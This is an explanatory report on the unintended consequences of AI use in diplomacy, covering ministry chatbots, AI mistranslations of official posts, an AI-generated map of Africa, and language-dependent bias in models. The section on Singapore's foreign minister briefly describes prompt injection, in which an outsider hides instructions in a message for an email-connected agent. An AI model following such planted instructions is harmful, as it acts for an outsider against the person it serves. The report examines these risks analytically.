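# Unintended consequences of using AI in diplomacy and foreign policy

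## What foreign ministries hand to AI, and what counts as an unintended consequence

Foreign ministries use artificial intelligence (AI) to translate documents, summarise reports, draft speeches and letters, estimate the risk of conflict and prepare for negotiations. Machine translation and statistical forecasting are fairly old, but most of the current interest dates from November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Ministries usually adopt these tools to save time or to know more, but they may also get unwanted results, such as a wrong sentence in an official letter, a false reading of a rival's plans, or a warning that the other side discounts because a machine may have written it. Some of the evidence on these effects comes from real incidents, and much of the rest comes from simulations in which AI systems advise imaginary governments or bargain with one another.

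### The work of diplomacy and the scale of delegation

Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the treaty that governs embassies, a diplomatic mission represents its state, protects the interests of that state and its citizens, negotiates with the host government, reports home on conditions in the country and promotes friendly relations. Embassies commonly do consular work as well, such as issuing passports and visas and helping citizens in trouble. At home, officials advise ministers. All of this work depends on written communication, much of it in cables, the formal messages that pass between a capital and its posts abroad. The US State Department produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*, a page from the Technology Modernization Fund, the federal fund that helped pay for the department's chatbot.

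Delegation, as the word is used here, means letting an AI system do part of this work. It comes in degrees.

| Point on the scale | What the AI system does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying material | Finds, translates, sorts or summarises information | Judges the information and decides what to do with it |
| Drafting | Writes a text | Checks, edits and sends it |
| Recommending | Proposes or ranks courses of action | Chooses |
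| Acting without prior approval | Sends the message or makes the offer | Supervises, and corrects mistakes afterwards |

The last row usually involves an AI agent. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as sending messages or using software, whereas a chatbot only answers questions.

The scale describes formal authority, which can be a poor guide to influence. If an AI summary of a long speech leaves out the one conciliatory sentence, it has already shaped the minister's decision, even though the AI only supplied material. An officer who approves AI drafts after a ten-second glance still has the right to decide but leaves most of the deciding to the AI.

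### How a language model produces text

Many of the newer tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to predict text. *AI for Diplomats*, a primer from Harvard's Belfer Center, explains how LLMs produce answers. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model estimates which token is likely to come next, the software adds one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

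Training has three stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions of words, and its internal settings shift so that its predictions improve. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of good answers to the kinds of requests users will make. In the final stage, people rate competing answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly.

This procedure doesn't require the model to check whether a sentence is true. Suppose a desk officer asks which article of a fisheries treaty covers inspections at sea. A model trained on hundreds of treaties can produce a sentence in the right form, with an article number, even if it was never trained on that treaty. It produces correct and incorrect numbers by the same process and in the same confident prose. Fluent, specific writing about a treaty is some evidence that a human colleague has read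 it, but much weaker evidence that an LLM has drawn on its text. Plausible but false output is called fabrication or, often, hallucination.

Delcker (2023) warned in *Where AI Can Replace Diplomats* that such systems fabricate facts whenever their training data lacks an answer. That is too sweeping for current tools, many of which search a database and give the model the relevant document along with the question. Retrieval helps a good deal with the treaty example, but the model still writes the answer and can misstate a document that the search correctly found.

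### What ministries use now

The State Department introduced its internal chatbot, StateChat, in 2024. It grew from 150 testers to 8,000 and then to more than 62,000 users by June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook*. StateChat can draw on sensitive but unclassified internal cables, shared files and official reports. A related tool answers questions from the department's 30,000-page Foreign Affairs Manual. The often-quoted figure of 98 per cent adoption refers to diplomatic posts, not individual staff, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*.

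Most of this is supplying material and drafting. The department's translation software also produces first drafts, which human translators always review, according to the Belfer Center's primer. A statistical model that estimates the risk of mass killings of civilians in each country is closer to recommending, because it helps a bureau decide where to put its resources. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) reported another use closer to recommending, in which StateChat would help pick the officers who sit on the panels that decide promotions. A poor choice of officers would affect careers inside the service, and foreign governments only indirectly, if at all.

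Agents are the next step in the department's plans. In April 2026 its acting chief data and AI officer, Amy Ritualo, described the work as exploratory, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). Her main example was the paperwork of moving diplomats and their families between posts every two or three years. She said agents might stress-test a policy, but people would make the foreign policy decisions. The playbook that the department published that July describes a possible use closer to daily diplomacy. While an officer drafts a cable on visa policy, one agent would flag the relevant guidance without being asked, another would check related cables and a third would suggest formatting, also unprompted. The officer would still write and send the cable, but the agents would help choose what the officer reads while writing it.

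Germany, by contrast, has a data lab in every federal ministry. In Digital Watch's *Networking Session #26 Transforming Diplomacy for a Shared Tomorrow* (2025), Claire Patzig, a computer scientist at the foreign office's Data Innovation Lab, described three projects that were in development in June 2025: virtual embassies for places where Germany has no accessible mission, a tool to help negotiators keep up with the documents at UN climate conferences, and a prototype that lets young diplomats practice finding arguments quickly. Patzig also said that diplomacy has no agreed measure of success to test a tool against, unlike cancer detection, where a program has an accuracy rate. This difficulty applies to every ministry, and ministries have published little about how they test their tools.

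Britain's Foreign Office uses an LLM to draft replies to routine consular emails, such as those about lost passports, and officers approve or edit the drafts. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) describes this tool and "Victoria Shi", an AI-generated spokesperson that Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced in 2024 to deliver official consular statements. The Ukrainian case also involves diplomatic representation, because a synthetic face and voice speak for the state.

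During the Libyan peace process, the United Nations consulted the public online through Remesh, a commercial AI platform that collects answers from many people at once and identifies where they agree and disagree as they write. *The Role of AI in Modern Diplomacy* (2025), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, puts attendance at up to 1,000 people a session. Participants were anonymous and could write in Arabic dialects over slow mobile connections. Mint dates the consultations to late 2020, two years before ChatGPT. On the scale, this counts as supplying material, because the platform summarised opinion for mediators, who decided what to do with it. RSIS credits the platform with helping to shape the plan for Libya after the war but gives no measure of that influence, and neither source includes evidence on how well the participants represented Libyans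 as a whole.

### A foreign minister's own assistant

Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, built a personal AI agent in February 2026 and published its design that spring. The agent uses NanoClaw, open-source software that connects Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, to messaging services. Apart from the model, most of the system runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

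An LLM retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so most of the design concerns memory. Balakrishnan explains in *NanoClaw* that the system extracts individual facts, insights and style preferences from speeches, articles and conversations, and stores them in a database that links related entries. It then compiles them into readable pages, which he can review and correct. When a message arrives, the software searches for entries with a related meaning and adds them to the model's input. The agent also transcribes voice notes, runs scheduled briefings, and can read and send email.

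In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*, a talk to software developers that May, Balakrishnan (2026) said he was visiting 12 countries that month and needed to know about hundreds of people. He used the agent to look up facts, prepare briefs, write first drafts of speeches and work out answers to parliamentary questions. These uses are at the supplying and drafting end of the scale, but the agent's connection to email would let it go further. He has not said, in the talk or the published design, whether he approves each message before it goes out.

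The two accounts differ on what the system holds. Balakrishnan told the developers that a hacker would get little more than his phone number and summaries of foreign policy, and he recommended storing only published material. The design document refers to "personal and policy-sensitive content" and to private conversations in voice notes, and gives these as the reason for processing documents and audio on the device. But although the search also runs locally, the facts it finds go to Claude in the prompt, so some of the stored content presumably leaves the device with each question. A reader of the design also worried about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a message and the model follows them as though they came from its user.

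Balakrishnan has published no list of things the assistant must not do, only more general limits. He told the developers that people can delegate work but "cannot delegate accountability", and that they cannot outsource their own understanding. Months before he built the agent, he had warned the UN Security Council against outsourcing the strategic parts of diplomacy and deterrence (Balakrishnan, 2025, *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*). For eighty years, he argued, both had rested on the assumption that the other side was a human being with inhibitions and an instinctive value for life. In October 2026 he added that governments remain responsible for decisions on the use of force (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). These statements rule out delegating strategic decisions but leave many less strategic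 tasks open to AI. He told the developers, perhaps half in jest, that he dreamed of having the agent answer supplementary questions in Parliament, though he was unsure that this would be legal.

In most known uses of AI in diplomacy, the AI assists a person who is formally in charge of the result. Full delegation is known mainly from experiments. An early one was Cicero, a system from Meta that played the board game Diplomacy online, writing its own messages to other players and choosing its own moves. Delcker reports that only one of 82 opponents voiced a suspicion that Cicero was a machine, and that it scored more than double the human average. Its success shows that a machine could negotiate convincingly in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, but we can infer little from it about treaty negotiations.

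### The benefits claimed

More figures exist for time saved than for any other benefit, but they all come from people who run or use the tools. In a State Department survey, 90 per cent of regular StateChat users said it saved them time. The Technology Modernization Fund reports an average saving of two hours a week per user and a total of 20,000 hours a week across the main uses. Those figures are hard to reconcile, since two hours for each of 62,000 users would be about 124,000 hours. Either the average describes a much smaller group of frequent users or the total leaves out a large part of the use. Among people who said they saved no time, common complaints were poor answers and checking that took longer than doing the task by hand, so some of the reported savings may come from people who check less.

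AI could also help small delegations, though this use is less tested. Unlike large states, small ones cannot send a specialist to every meeting of a conference. Raja Mohan, in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, suggests that five people with good AI tools could possibly match the analysis and drafting of a mission of fifty. This is a columnist's conjecture that no trial has tested, but the need is real. At the German session, Maureen Hilliard of the Cook Islands described Pacific governments whose members come from small communities and have no training in such work. Patzig said her lab planned to release its climate negotiation tool as open source, and Balakrishnan's cheap computer shows that a user needs little equipment.

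However, Raja Mohan's estimate assumes a "sovereign AI stack", meaning systems that the state controls, which few small states have. Balakrishnan's own agent depends on an American company's model, and he believes such companies are subsidising their prices. A small delegation that relies on such a service gains capacity but also becomes dependent on the company that provides it.

### When a consequence is unintended

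In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published an essay on why purposeful action often has unforeseen results. Three of the causes he gave apply well to the use of AI in diplomacy.

The first is ignorance, where the person acting does not know enough to predict the outcome. A ministry may have tested its translation tool in French and Arabic but not know how well it works in Lao. The second is error, where the person has the knowledge but reasons badly, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. For example, an official who has found fifty summaries in a row accurate stops opening the originals. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Merton's third cause is wanting the immediate result so much that one does not consider later ones. Mint's columnist describes a possible case, in which an AI assistant drafts the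 briefs and speeches that junior diplomats have learned their trade by writing. A ministry that automates this work to save hours now could find in fifteen years that fewer of its staff can tell a good draft from a bad one.

In this report, an unintended consequence is an outcome of a government's deliberate decision to use AI that the government neither wanted nor planned for. Merton's term, "unanticipated consequences", also covers welcome ones. A ministry may know that its chatbot sometimes makes things up and accept the risk, but if an invented quotation then reaches another government, that outcome is still unintended.

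Deliberate misuse, such as a government commissioning a deepfake (a synthetic video or recording of a real person) to discredit a foreign minister, is a separate matter because the deception is intended. But one government's deliberate deception can become an unintended consequence for another that uses AI. Slunkin cites a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network 33 per cent of the time. The network spread those claims deliberately. If another country's foreign ministry asks its own AI assistant for a briefing and passes one of them to its minister as fact, that is an unintended consequence of the ministry's use of AI.

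## How errors in translation and official documents reach other governments

An error in an internal briefing misleads one government, but an error in a public text under a minister's name can mislead or offend others. Such errors tend to become public in the same way. An official uses a machine to translate or draft a text, the machine makes a mistake, and someone checks the result in a hurry or nobody checks it. The text then appears on a website, a social network or a conference screen, where foreign readers may take it for the state's own words.

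Many of those readers can't check the original, and some who can check it don't. In October 2017, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian construction worker's Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. No Arabic-speaking officer had read his post before the arrest, according to *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), an article on an interpreter's blog. A diplomat who reads a foreign minister's post in machine translation depends on the software just as the police did.

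### A vulgar name in Burmese

An early case came in January 2020, when China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Myanmar. The official Facebook page of Aung San Suu Kyi, then the country's civilian leader, carried a statement about the visit in Burmese. Reuters reported that Facebook's English translation rendered Xi's name as "Mr Shithole". Facebook said its Burmese data did not contain Xi's name, so the software had guessed. In the company's tests, other Burmese words beginning with "xi" or "shi" gave the same result. Google's translation tool did not make the mistake.

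Facebook apologised and fixed the fault. The error was embarrassing but easy to recognise, because hardly anyone would believe that Suu Kyi's office had written the phrase.

### Modi's greeting to the Maldives

On 26 January 2026, India's Republic Day, President Mohamed Muizzu of the Maldives congratulated India on X. Prime Minister Narendra Modi replied with thanks and good wishes in Dhivehi, the national language of the Maldives. Grok, the AI assistant built into X, mistranslated the reply into English. The translation described celebrations of India's "77th Independence Day" in the Maldives and called a government there "involved in the anti-India campaigns of the people". Hindustan Times' *AI gone wrong* printed this translation, which the newspaper's staff had seen, and the correction that later replaced it.

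Muizzu had won the presidency in 2023 after campaigning against India's military presence, and the slogan "India Out" was familiar in both countries. A complaint from Modi about anti-India campaigns was therefore believable, unlike "Mr Shithole".

The corrected version opens with "Thank you, President Muizzu", while the false one opens with "Sukuriyya, Raayithun Majlis". *Sukuriyya* is a spelling of the Dhivehi word for thanks, and the other two words resemble the name of the Maldivian parliament. The false version later refers to "this Sukuriya government", turning the word for thanks into the name of a government. Nothing in Modi's message corresponds to the campaigns. Perhaps Grok extracted little from the Dhivehi beyond the names of the two countries and then produced the kind of sentence that often appears near those names in the news.

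Neither government had chosen Grok as its translator. Modi's side decided to write in Dhivehi and publish on X, and X supplied the translation. NDTV pointed out in *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* that the false text came from an AI tool and not from the Indian government. Strictly speaking, this was an unintended consequence of X's decision to use AI, not India's. But any foreign ministry that posts on X runs the same risk, and its staff may not notice an error because they read the post in the language they wrote it in.

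The exposure grew in April 2026, when X began to translate posts automatically for users around the world, so that Grok's version appears in the timeline without anyone pressing a button, according to *X gai online khabaruthakuge surukheethah nubaikoh tharujamaavanee keevve?* (2026) in SunOnline, a Maldivian newspaper. SunOnline's Dhivehi headlines were appearing on X as unrelated and sometimes obscene English phrases with the label "translated from Estonian". The newspaper could not change what X displayed, but some readers blamed its staff, and a few sent screenshots to the management and asked it to discipline whoever was responsible.

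By contrast, the X users whom Indian outlets quoted in January blamed Grok, and some suspected deliberate propaganda. One had put the same post through ChatGPT and Perplexity, another AI service, and found that their results differed from Grok's. Even after the correction, an accurate English version was hard to find, and readers who didn't know Dhivehi had no good way to choose between the versions available. In the revised translation, Modi wishes the people of the Maldives a happy future. *Elon Musk's Grok Wrongly Translates PM Modi's Maldives Post* (Singh, 2026) gives an "actual" message that wishes the same to the people of India. In NDTV's version, Modi congratulates Muizzu on India's own national day.

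### Why some languages fail more often

Translation systems learn most directly from sentences that people have already translated. English and French have many millions of these sentence pairs, from parliaments, international organisations and the web. Dhivehi, which has a few hundred thousand speakers and little text online, is what engineers call a low-resource language.

The shortage causes errors at several stages. Software has to identify a language before it can translate it, and SunOnline attributes the Estonian labels to a failure at this stage, especially when people write Dhivehi in Latin letters. The labels support the newspaper's explanation, but it isn't a measurement. A model with little training in a language will also lack many of its words and names, as Facebook's lacked Xi's name. The same model has usually been trained on a great deal of English, so it can produce a fluent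 English sentence even when it has captured very little of the source. Older programs often left unknown words untranslated, which looked clumsy but let readers see the problem.

In *ChatGPT MT*, Robinson, Ogayo, Mortensen and colleagues (2023) tested how well OpenAI's models translated 204 languages. The models did well in some widely used languages but worse than a conventional translation system in 84.1 per cent of the languages tested. The amount of data available for a language was the best predictor of how well ChatGPT translated it.

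Newer models translate much better. Deutsch, Briakou, Caswell and colleagues (2025) compared LLMs with commercial translation services in *WMT24++*, using texts from news, literature, social media and speech. LLMs came first in all 55 languages and dialects. The scores came from software that compares each output with a human translation, and the researchers said that human judges still needed to confirm them. Even the top-ranked translation may still not be good enough for an official letter. The 55 include Estonian but not Dhivehi or Burmese, so we can learn little from the result about the languages in the two cases above.

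Plenty of training data doesn't prevent every translation error. In April 2026 Grok translated an announcement about a video game into Japanese and replaced the title *Witch on the Holy Night* with that of another well-known series, according to Iikura-Gross in *That Time xAI's Grok AI Mistranslated Witch on the Holy Night*. The rest of the announcement came through, unlike Modi's message, which was almost entirely lost. But in diplomacy a single wrong name can cause problems. In February 2025 an AI subtitle service at NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, used the Chinese name, Diaoyu, for islands that Japan controls and calls the Senkakus. China also claims the islands, and NHK ended the service. The subtitle identified the right islands, so a general test of accuracy might not have counted it as a mistake.

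### The State Department's map of Africa

Public errors can also start with a request instead of a source text. On 26 July 2026, the US State Department held a session in Rio de Janeiro on its new health agreements with African governments, just before the opening of AIDS 2026, the largest international conference on the disease. The speaker was Jeff Graham, the acting US global AIDS coordinator, who runs PEPFAR, the main American programme against HIV. One of his slides showed a map of Africa with six partner countries highlighted. *The US State Department Redraws the Map of Africa* (Bass, 2026), published the same day, included the image, and Global News (2026) later described it in detail.

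| Country | Where it is | What the slide showed |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | West African coast | A landlocked country in the Sahara |
| Mozambique | South-east coast | A country in the Horn of Africa |
| Côte d'Ivoire | West African coast | A landlocked country on the other side of the continent |
| Uganda | Inland East Africa | Roughly the right place, with the wrong borders |
| Malawi | Inland south-east Africa | Roughly the right place, with the wrong borders |
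| Cameroon | Central African coast | A name with no line to any country |

There was also a coloured country with no name, and the colours of the labels did not match those of the countries.

Reports differ on the extent of the errors. Africanews (2026) wrote that the map mislabelled every country on the continent, but the slide named only six. Hansler (2026), in *State Department says it made ‘an unfortunate error’ when it mislabeled countries*, wrote more precisely that the labels were wrong for all the countries the map identified. Some accounts said the map placed Côte d'Ivoire in East Africa, while others, including Bass's and CTV News' *US admits error after flawed Africa map shown at AIDS conference*, said southern Africa. The borders were distorted enough to allow either reading. Some corrections also contained errors. Bass apologised for a mistake in her first description, and Health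 Policy Watch's *US Government Burns Goodwill With Incorrect Map of Africa* put Mozambique on the west coast.

The evidence that AI produced the map is good but incomplete. Reuters found a watermark in the image that indicates OpenAI tools, according to its report in The Jerusalem Post, *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference*. OpenAI said it was investigating. The watermark does not show what the staff member asked for, or whether the tool drew the whole map or altered an existing one. Bluewin's *U.S. Government Incorrectly Labels Every African Country on a Map* cautioned that the available information did not establish how anyone had used AI. Still, the errors are typical of an image generator, which makes pictures from patterns in its training images. Mapping software draws borders from stored coordinates, so it would be hard to change Uganda's shape by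 accident.

The State Department blamed a team member who "hastily altered the slide deck" immediately before the session. The statement that Global News quoted did not mention AI. A person in a hurry is tempted to use AI because it can produce a finished map in a minute, but has no time to check the map against an atlas. Graham then displayed the slide without noticing the errors. South African officials had similarly missed apparently fabricated citations in a draft AI policy that they withdrew in April, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026). Cameron Hudson, a former State Department official, blamed junior staff working with too little supervision. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, blamed the firing of career experts and an attempt to "have AI conduct diplomacy", according to Kahawatungu's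 *US admits 'unfortunate error' after mislabelling countries on map of Africa*. These explanations are compatible, since an experienced Africa officer would have seen the errors at once, whether a person or AI had made the map.

According to the department, the audience included high-level delegations from many African countries, who would have known that Nigeria is not in the Sahara. Unlike Grok's translation, the map misled nobody about its subject. It caused offence because of what people inferred about the government that displayed it. Kenneth Ngure, a Kenyan professor and president-elect of the International AIDS Society, called the map disheartening and said African countries "must be taken seriously". A Cameroonian commentary, allAfrica's *Le pays absent* (2026), treated the error as a sign of how Washington sees the continent. Bass, an expert on AIDS policy and a critic of the administration's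 health strategy, saw it as a sign of a wider carelessness with facts.

The department called the map "an unfortunate error" and took "full responsibility for the confusion and misrepresentation it caused". Press accounts differ on whether this was an apology. Gachie (2026), writing for Kenyan readers in *US State Department regrets "unfortunate error" after map mislabels every African country*, described it as a formal apology, and Africanews also wrote that the department had apologised. Health Policy Watch objected that the department had not apologised for failing to locate its own partners. The quoted statements accept responsibility but do not include "sorry" or any equivalent.

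### How much damage the errors did

Singh wrote of the Modi case that "the damage was done" before the correction, but named no official who had complained and no policy that had changed. NDTV more cautiously described a potential effect on public opinion. Reports on Grok's translation describe nothing like the dispute between the same two countries in January 2024, when three Maldivian deputy ministers insulted Modi on social media in their own words. The Maldives suspended them, India summoned the Maldivian envoy, and Indian celebrities joined calls to boycott the islands as a holiday destination.

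In the Burmese case, Xi and Suu Kyi signed dozens of agreements on the day the error came to light.

The map probably did more harm, though that harm is difficult to separate from the effect of US funding cuts. Health Policy Watch, which had a reporter at the session, wrote that the US had earned some goodwill by agreeing to discuss its new strategy, but that this "rapidly evaporated" when the map appeared. However, aidsmap's *New US HIV agreements leave civil society and key populations* (2026) reported that activists had taken the stage minutes into Graham's talk, chanting "You lie, people die". They were protesting against cuts to PEPFAR. American spending on HIV abroad had fallen from $6.7 billion in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Ending the Aids pandemic requires more than science* (2026) in the South African newspaper Business Day. The newspaper agreed that the map had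 undermined goodwill but considered the cuts "far more serious".

Later events give no clear sign of lasting damage. At the end of July, the administration said it had signed health agreements with 34 countries. By World AIDS Day, 1 December, the number was 36 of an expected 71, according to GZERO Media's *The world has the tools to end AIDS*. The slow progress after July could have many causes, and a government that resented the map might not say so publicly. The open disputes, with Zimbabwe and South Africa, had other causes, and neither country was among the six on the slide. Washington ended health funding to Zimbabwe after a disagreement over sharing health data, and it tied its withdrawal from South Africa to that country's land policy.

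People made errors of this kind long before generative AI. In 2019 Ethiopia's foreign ministry published a map of Africa on its website that showed Somalia as part of Ethiopia. The ministry expressed regret for the "confusion and misunderstanding", as Garowe Online's *Ethiopia apologizes for map that erases Somalia* reported. The map had fewer errors than the one in Rio but was arguably more dangerous, because the two countries had fought over their border and a Somali reader could see it as a territorial claim. In 2009 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, gave her Russian counterpart a red button that was supposed to read "reset", but the Russian word on it meant "overload". He corrected her in front of the cameras, and the two countries signed a major arms control treaty the following year.

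Human translation has also had far worse results than anything documented for AI. In the Treaty of Wuchale of 1889, the Amharic text allowed Ethiopia's emperor to use Italy's help in dealing with other governments, while the Italian text required him to. Italy claimed a protectorate based on its version, the emperor rejected the claim, and the dispute led to war. Historians disagree about whether the discrepancy was an accident, but it mattered so much because the treaty was binding and Italy wanted to enforce the wrong version. A holiday greeting and a conference slide are not binding, so the limited harm from errors in them is weak evidence of what a similar machine error would do in a treaty or a ceasefire.

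We can't tell from these cases whether machines or people make more mistakes, because nobody reports the translations that go well. But a machine's errors can spread further. Clinton's button contained one wrong word, and the man who received it could correct it on the spot. Grok translates for readers all over the world at once, so a weakness in its Dhivehi can affect every Maldivian official who posts on X. Nine months after the Modi case, SunOnline's headlines were still coming out as Estonian.

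## How AI can misread another government's intentions

A foreign ministry's misreading of another government's plans can go unnoticed for much longer than a mistranslated public greeting, because the ministry rarely sees that government's private papers and may learn the truth only from events. AI is beginning to play a part in interpreting other governments' plans. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical staff officer at US European Command who gives an LLM data on recent Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Russia. Good advice depends on why the troops moved, so the answer will contain a guess about Russian intentions, even if the officer didn't ask for one.

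### From reports to a judgement

Suppose a country moves three divisions towards a neighbour's border and calls it an exercise. In the neighbour's foreign ministry, software collects public statements and indicators such as fuel deliveries. An LLM summarises them, another program scores the likelihood of an attack, and an official takes the score to the minister. Tools for each of these steps exist.

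AI software can collect only what someone has said, written or measured. The political scientist James Fearon explained in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" why such material often lacks the most important facts. Because war harms both sides, two governments that agreed on how it would probably end and how much each would sacrifice to win could usually find a settlement that both preferred to fighting. But each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it can often get better terms by exaggerating them. The decisive information is therefore private, and collecting more public statements doesn't remove the speakers' motive to mislead.

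During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, aerial photographs showed President Kennedy that Soviet missiles were on the island. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* quotes military scholars who argue that his central question was how far the Soviet Union would go, which photographs could not show.

Some governments fake the signs that others use to judge their intentions. Egypt disguised its preparations for the war of October 1973 as another in a series of military exercises near the Suez Canal. Israel had mobilised at some expense that spring, but no attack came, and its military intelligence rated war unlikely until hours before the October attack. An AI system trained on the earlier exercises would have learned that such troop movements are not followed by an attack.

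An LLM that condenses forty diplomatic reports into one page might leave out caveats. For example, one report might mention field hospitals near the border but add that the only source has been wrong before. The summary might keep the hospitals and drop the warning about the source, which takes up only half a sentence in the report. Elbaum and Panter list omission among the known faults of LLMs and add that a model cannot detect whether relevant context is missing. How often summaries of diplomatic reports lose such caveats is unknown.

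A bank can train a model on millions of loans, but a program that scores the danger of war has few past wars between states to learn from, and they differ greatly from one another. Peaceful outcomes are also hard to interpret. If a rival withdrew its troops after a warning, it may have given up a planned attack or never have planned one. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) calls this problem "contested ground truth", because governments' preferences are partly private and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Keren Yarhi-Milo, an international relations scholar cited by Just Security, warns that a simplified model can draw attention to indicators that make sense within its dataset but mislead outside it.

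Finally, the minister interprets the score. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that decision-makers fit new information to what they already believe and tend to see another government's actions as more centrally planned than they are. A minister who already expects an attack will probably accept a score of 70 per cent without asking about the field hospitals, while one who trusts the rival may dismiss the same score as a computer's mistake. Automation bias makes unquestioning acceptance more likely, because a number looks like a measurement even when it summarises guesses.

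### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate warning system can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose that a rival prepares an attack in 1 month in 1,000. The system detects 95 per cent of these preparations, and it raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other months. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm:

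P(preparations, given an alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

An alarm therefore means about a 4.5 per cent chance that an attack is coming. Quiet months are so much more common than dangerous ones that false alarms in 2 per cent of them far outnumber correct alarms in 95 per cent of the dangerous ones.

A natural precaution is to ask a second system. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first system's, its agreement raises the chance to about 69 per cent. But if it makes exactly the same errors, it will always agree, and the chance stays the same. The table shows the outcomes over 100,000 months.

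| Evidence | Months with preparations | Months without | Chance of preparations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| One alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Two alarms, half the false alarms shared | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Two alarms, identical errors | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

The fourth row is probably closer to real life than the third, and its result is much nearer to 4.5 than to 69. Correlated error occurs when several systems make the same mistake because they share a model, supplier or data. It therefore removes most of the value of a second opinion well before the two systems become identical.

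A misreading would also be hard to notice. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared vendors and model families could cause failures across several ministries and allies at once, and that secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing how many governments rely on the same systems. Two allies could each receive an alarm from the same company's model and treat the other's alarm as confirmation. Moscow did something similar in the 1980s under the RYAN programme, when it demanded alarming reports from its officers and then treated those reports as evidence.

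The imaginary system would still be useful. A month without an alarm would reassure the ministry by lowering the chance of preparations from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. If other evidence had put the chance at 1 in 10, as it might in a crisis, an alarm would raise it to 84 per cent. But the ministry would have to estimate that initial chance itself. It would also have to know the system's error rates, and with so few attacks to test against, a claim of 95 per cent detection would be mostly guesswork.

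### Answers that change with the language

Researchers can test a model's consistency without knowing any government's secrets by asking it the same question in several languages. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) did this with BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They asked each question in English and in the languages of the countries that claim the territory. GPT-4 named the country in control 76.9 per cent of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63.2 per cent of the time when asked in the other claimants' languages. When asked about Crimea, it answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, though it also mentioned international recognition of Ukraine's claim in the Russian answer and the illegality of the annexation in the Ukrainian one.

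The researchers then told the model to begin its answers with "As a UN peacekeeper". This halved the gap between languages and produced "Ukraine" in both answers on Crimea. But it made the answers on the Golan Heights inconsistent. GPT-4 had answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, but with the instruction its Arabic answer changed to "Syria". An analyst who adds a neutral-sounding instruction can't assume that the answers will become more consistent.

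That model is old, but later work has found similar effects. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, asked models to judge historical events on which countries disagree, and found that swapping the countries' names could change the judgement. Simple instructions to avoid bias helped little. Asking in a country's language doesn't always produce answers that favour that country. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), which covers four East Asian disputes, questions in Korean often drew answers favouring Korea, but questions in Japanese rarely drew answers favouring Japan. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 of 17 models took inconsistent positions on Taiwan in Chinese and English. That count is probably too high, since it seems to include a Chinese model whose results were consistent because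 it failed every question in both languages.

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) is the broadest and most recent test. It measured how far GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. One pair of statements was directly about intentions. The pro-Russian statement gave security concerns as Russia's main motive for invading, and the pro-Ukrainian one gave ambitions to dominate Ukraine. The score was average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100, so a negative score meant that the models leaned towards Ukraine. They did so in every language, but the score was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central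 African Republic.

Chupilkin grouped the scores by countries' official languages and found that countries whose languages drew more Russia-leaning answers tended to view Russia more favourably and give Ukraine less aid. He suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training data, but he did not trace any. The model's weakness in some languages could explain part of the result. Laos and the Maldives are towards the Russia-leaning end, and a model that handles Lao or Dhivehi badly might give more middling scores.

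The study also gives evidence that different companies' models share some errors. The three companies' models ranked the countries in a similar order, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The causes of the war do not depend on the language of the question, so at least some of this shared variation must be error. A ministry that checks one company's model against another's is therefore not getting an independent second opinion.

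### Text that shifts the answers

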